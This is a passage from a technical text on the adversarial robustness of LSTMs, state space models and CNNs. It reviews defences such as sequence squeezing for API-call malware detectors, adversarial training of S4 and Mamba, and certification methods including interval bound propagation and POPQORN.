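A builder can also screen a network's inputs without changing the network. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried this on LSTMs that detect malware from the sequence of API calls, or requests to the operating system, that a program makes. There are 314 kinds of call, and the LSTM classifies a window of 140 calls at a time. The attacker hides malware by inserting up to 93 harmless calls in each window without removing any, so the program still works.

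Their defence, sequence squeezing, has four steps:

1. Learn a vector for each kind of call, so that calls used in similar contexts have similar vectors.
2. Merge the closest vectors until 157 groups remain. Two variants of the same request, such as GetUserNameA and GetUserNameW, end up together.
3. Replace every call in the input with the representative of its group.
4. Run the LSTM on both versions, and reject the input as adversarial if the two confidence scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest difference in the training data.

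Rosenberg and colleagues summarise their results as a cut in attack success from 99.9% to 15%. Whether the 15% figure holds depends on what the attacker knows. The table shows the share of attacks that got past each defence, calculated from the reported detection rates.

| Defence | Attacker uses a substitute network | Attacker knows the network | Attacker knows network and defence | Clean accuracy |
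|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Sequence squeezing | 51.4% | 13.0% | 61.2% | 90.8% |
| Nine LSTMs on different stretches | 43.2% | 13.7% | 77.3% | 92.3% |
| Search for suspicious runs of five calls | 24.6% | 24.6% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.6% | 51.7% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

The reduction to about 15% applies to an attacker who has the LSTM's weights but doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who knows about squeezing inserts only calls that squeezing leaves unchanged, and repeats the attack until the sequence gets similar scores with and without squeezing. This attack succeeds 61% of the time. Rosenberg and colleagues stopped after ten rounds on each sequence, so an attacker who ran more rounds might succeed more often.

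The middle columns also show that squeezing stopped 87% of attacks computed on the real network but only about half of those computed on a substitute. An attacker with the real weights can also build a substitute, so the 13% of attacks that got through understates what that attacker could achieve. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that attacks that transfer use calls closer in meaning to the originals, which would make them harder to detect by squeezing.

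Adversarial training did badly here, but the study used a weak form of it. It generated 14,000 attacked programs, put them into the training set in place of the originals, and trained once, without generating new attacks against the updated weights. The result is therefore weak evidence of how adversarial training performs when new attacks are generated at every update.

### State space models under adversarial training

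Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, generated new attacks at every training update. They trained five designs to classify images one pixel at a time: S4 and DSS, which have fixed coefficients; S5, which lets the inputs mix inside the recurrence; Mega, which adds attention; and Mamba. On CIFAR-10, each sequence had 1,024 steps and the attack budget was 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. They tested the models with 10-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of an image.

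| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | S4 | DSS | S5 | Mega | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean | 78.8 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 79.1 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary training, AutoAttack | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| PGD training, clean | 64.7 | 64.9 | 53.9 | 72.5 | 58.7 |
| PGD training, under PGD | 36.2 | 37.3 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 36.0 |
| PGD training, AutoAttack | 30.9 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
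| TRADES, AutoAttack | 30.6 | 32.6 | 26.6 | 37.5 | 29.9 |

All five failed almost completely without adversarial training, as ordinary CNNs do. Adversarial training raised their accuracy under AutoAttack to roughly 26% to 38%, and training with PGD lowered their accuracy on clean images by 7 to 16 points. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN did better, reaching 45.8% under 20-step PGD at a similar attack budget, but it was a far larger network and processed each image as a grid.

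Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps most and that Mamba's input-dependent updates do not help. The AutoAttack figures are less clear, because Mega ranked first after TRADES training but last after PGD training, where Mamba ranked first.

FreeAT, which needs fewer passes through the network than full PGD training, gave S4 weaker protection. S4 trained with FreeAT had 15.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about half of what it had with full PGD training.

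On MNIST, PGD training made the S4 network look robust when it was not. The network scored 99.9% under PGD but only 53.3% on clean digits. A proper attack can never raise accuracy, because it can always leave the input unchanged. The network had apparently learned to recognise the traces that PGD leaves, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. S4 trained with TRADES avoided this problem, scoring 99.3% on clean digits and 89.0% under AutoAttack. Testing an adversarially trained recurrent network only with the attack used in training could therefore miss a complete failure.

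Qi and colleagues also try to explain why pure state space models gain so little. They prove that the output error has a lower bound that grows with sequence length. But the bound is proportional to the square of the average change, so it is zero for an attack whose upward and downward changes cancel. It also depends on weights that training can alter.

Their explanation of why errors can explode in Mamba is wrong. They predict that this can happen as the step size Δ approaches zero, because the formula for the input's weight then divides by a number close to zero. But the formula also multiplies by a number that shrinks equally fast, so the weight falls towards zero along with Δ. They did, however, measure large error growth in Mamba. After TRADES training, the relative difference between clean and attacked signals grew more than 40-fold as the signals passed through the recurrent layers.

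Their remedy multiplies each recurrent layer's output by a factor computed from that output, and adds an offset. In S4 models trained with TRADES, the ReLU version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.6% to 35.9% and clean accuracy from 63.9% to 68.7%. The sigmoid version, which scales the output much as an LSTM's output gate does, reached 34.7% and 67.7%. LSTMs may therefore respond better to adversarial training than plain state space models do, but Qi and colleagues did not train any LSTMs.

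### Training forecasters against hidden attacks

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports still smaller gains for Spacetime, a state space model that predicts the next values of a series. Instead of the usual budget, the attacker is limited by an alarm and may change the past readings by any amount that does not set it off. Anand and Pappas trained the forecaster, attacked it with PGD until just before the alarm would sound, and trained it further on the attacked readings paired with the correct future values.

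| Average forecast error, before → after adversarial training | Clean readings | Attacked readings |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

On river flow, the extra training cut the error under attack by 16%, but only because the forecasts improved in general. The error that the attack added rose from 1.44 to 2.75. On births, the attack had barely any effect even before the extra training. It did serious harm only on traffic, where the training cut the error by 5%.

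The attack was probably too weak to train on. Training against an attack lowers the worst loss only if the attack comes close to finding it. In a separate test with a simpler alarm, Anand and Pappas multiplied all the past readings by a single factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just under the threshold. This scaling attack needs no gradients, yet it raised the traffic error to 0.261 and the births error to 922, compared with 0.069 and 380 for PGD. However, it requires the attacker to know the values that the network is about to predict, which is a demanding condition.

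### Proving an answer with intervals

Every result so far depends on the attack. Certification removes that dependence by proving that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it:

1. Give each input entry the range from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For a weighted sum, find the lowest total by taking the low end of each range with a positive weight and the high end of each range with a negative one. Do the opposite for the highest total.
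3. For a sigmoid, tanh or ReLU, apply the function to both ends. This works because none of these functions ever falls as its input rises.
4. For a product of two ranges, multiply all four pairs of ends and keep the smallest and largest results.
5. Certify the answer if the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label.

An LSTM needs the fourth rule because its gates multiply other signals. Suppose that at one step f is in [0.8, 0.9], the old cell value c is in [0.5, 0.6], i is in [0.4, 0.5] and g is in [−0.1, 0.2].

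| Part of the update | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| f × old c | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.14 |
| i × g | 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.15 |
| New c | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The range nearly triples in width in one step. If the gates and the candidate keep the same ranges, the width is 0.45 after the second step and 0.57 after the third, and it eventually approaches 1.5. In a real LSTM the width can grow faster, because a wider cell range widens the range of the hidden state, which widens the ranges of the gates.

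Some of this growth reflects real uncertainty, but some arises because interval arithmetic treats f, c, i and g as if each could reach its extreme value independently, although they all depend on the same inputs. In a GRU, for example, the new state is (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate, where z is the gate. If the old state and the candidate are both exactly 0.5, the new state is 0.5 for any z. But for z in [0.4, 0.5], interval arithmetic gives [0.25, 0.30] for the first product and [0.20, 0.25] for the second, so the sum lies in [0.45, 0.55]. If the candidate stays at 0.5, the upper bound passes 0.6 after four steps. A network that outputs "yes" above 0.6 would then fail certification, even though no change in the gate could alter its output.

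Convolutions with ReLU are easier to bound because they contain no products of two uncertain signals. In the six-number classifier from the first section, the two active filter outputs are 3 and 2, and a budget of ε lets each fall by at most 2ε. Their total is therefore at least 5 − 4ε, which certifies the answer "rising" for every budget below 0.075. The bound is exact here, because the attack that moves four inputs reaches the threshold of 4.7 at that budget. Bounds for deeper CNNs are looser because ranges combine from layer to layer, but the number of layers does not grow with the input.

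Linear recurrences with fixed coefficients can also have exact bounds. For a linear version of Spacetime with one encoder and one decoder layer, Anand and Pappas write the whole forecast as a matrix H times the inputs. The largest singular value of H is the largest forecast error that an input change of Euclidean length 1 can cause. If the recurrence enlarges its state at each step, their bound on this error can grow exponentially with input length.

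### POPQORN

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, tightened the bounds for LSTMs and GRUs by replacing constant ranges with sloping ones. The product of a gate and another signal, σ(v) × z, is a curved surface over the two variables v and z. POPQORN finds one flat plane that lies above the surface throughout the permitted range and one that lies below it:

α_L v + β_L z + γ_L ≤ σ(v) × z ≤ α_U v + β_U z + γ_U

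The algorithm finds the coefficients by solving a small optimisation problem for each product. Because the planes are linear, it can substitute the formulas for v and z into them, then the formulas for the previous step, and so on back to the inputs. Contributions with opposite signs now cancel. In the GRU example, with both values fixed at 0.5, the two terms in z would cancel and leave exactly 0.5.

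This leaves two weighted sums of the inputs for each score, one a lower bound and the other an upper bound. Their extreme values within the budget follow from the same algebra as Goodfellow and colleagues' worst-case sum. POPQORN then tries larger and smaller budgets to find the certified radius, which is the largest budget at which the correct label is still certain to get the highest score.

Ko and colleagues cut MNIST digits into 4, 7 or 14 frames and trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on them. They compared the certified radius with the smallest successful change that a gradient attack found. The table gives averages under the maximum norm for networks with 32 hidden units.

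| Network and frames | Certified radius | Smallest change found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Plain recurrent, 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain recurrent, 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM, 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM, 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM, 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

For any single digit, the smallest change that fools the network lies between the certified radius and the size of the change found by the attack. For the LSTM with 14 frames, these bounds average 0.01 and 0.31, a range consistent with either a very fragile network or a fairly robust one.

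As the LSTM's sequences get longer, its certified radius halves, while the changes required for a successful attack grow slightly. The radius therefore probably shrinks because the bounds get looser, although a weaker attack on the longer sequences could hide some real loss of robustness. The plain network has no gates, yet its ratios are just as large. This suggests that, with POPQORN's planes, the gate products loosen the bounds only a little and most of the looseness comes from the number of steps.

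The time needed to prove robustness is another limit. On 16 graphics processors, the proofs for 1,000 digits took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14. Even 14 frames is far fewer steps than in the recordings and film reviews that LSTMs usually process.

Ko and colleagues also certified robustness to changes in one step at a time. On digits recorded as pen strokes, later points mostly had larger certified radii than earlier ones. They attribute this to the shape of the digit, since moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it. But bounds for early points also pass through more steps and so get looser, which would produce the same pattern. In a question classifier, the words with the smallest radii, meaning the most sensitive ones, made sense. The three most sensitive words included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a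 location.

### Certifying word substitutions

For text, an attacker may replace each word only with a substitute from a permitted list. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) derives interval rules for multiplication, so the same method covers CNNs, LSTMs and networks with attention. If the permitted words have the values 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 at one position of their vectors, that position gets the range [−0.1, 0.5]. A single pass with intervals covers all of the roughly 95 trillion versions of a review with 20 replaceable words and five choices for each.

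The paper also trains networks on the bounds themselves. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input an attack finds, but other permitted inputs may have a higher loss. Certified training lowers an upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions of a text, so when that limit is small, every version is safe. It also favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which tightens the bounds somewhat. Networks trained this way were provably robust on a large fraction of test texts across all the designs, including the LSTM. Recurrent networks therefore need not be brittle under word substitutions, at least for those on the list.

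Certified comparisons between LSTMs and CNNs need more care than comparisons under attack. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proved that, for some film reviews, replacing any one word with any other could not change a CNN's answer, because the certified radius was larger than the greatest distance between any two word vectors. The paper also compares the average radius per word that POPQORN gives for LSTMs with the one that CNN-Cert, a similar algorithm, gives for CNNs. A smaller radius for the LSTM could mean that it is more fragile, or only that its bounds are looser. An attack that succeeds just outside the certified radius would settle the question for that input by showing that the bound is nearly tight.
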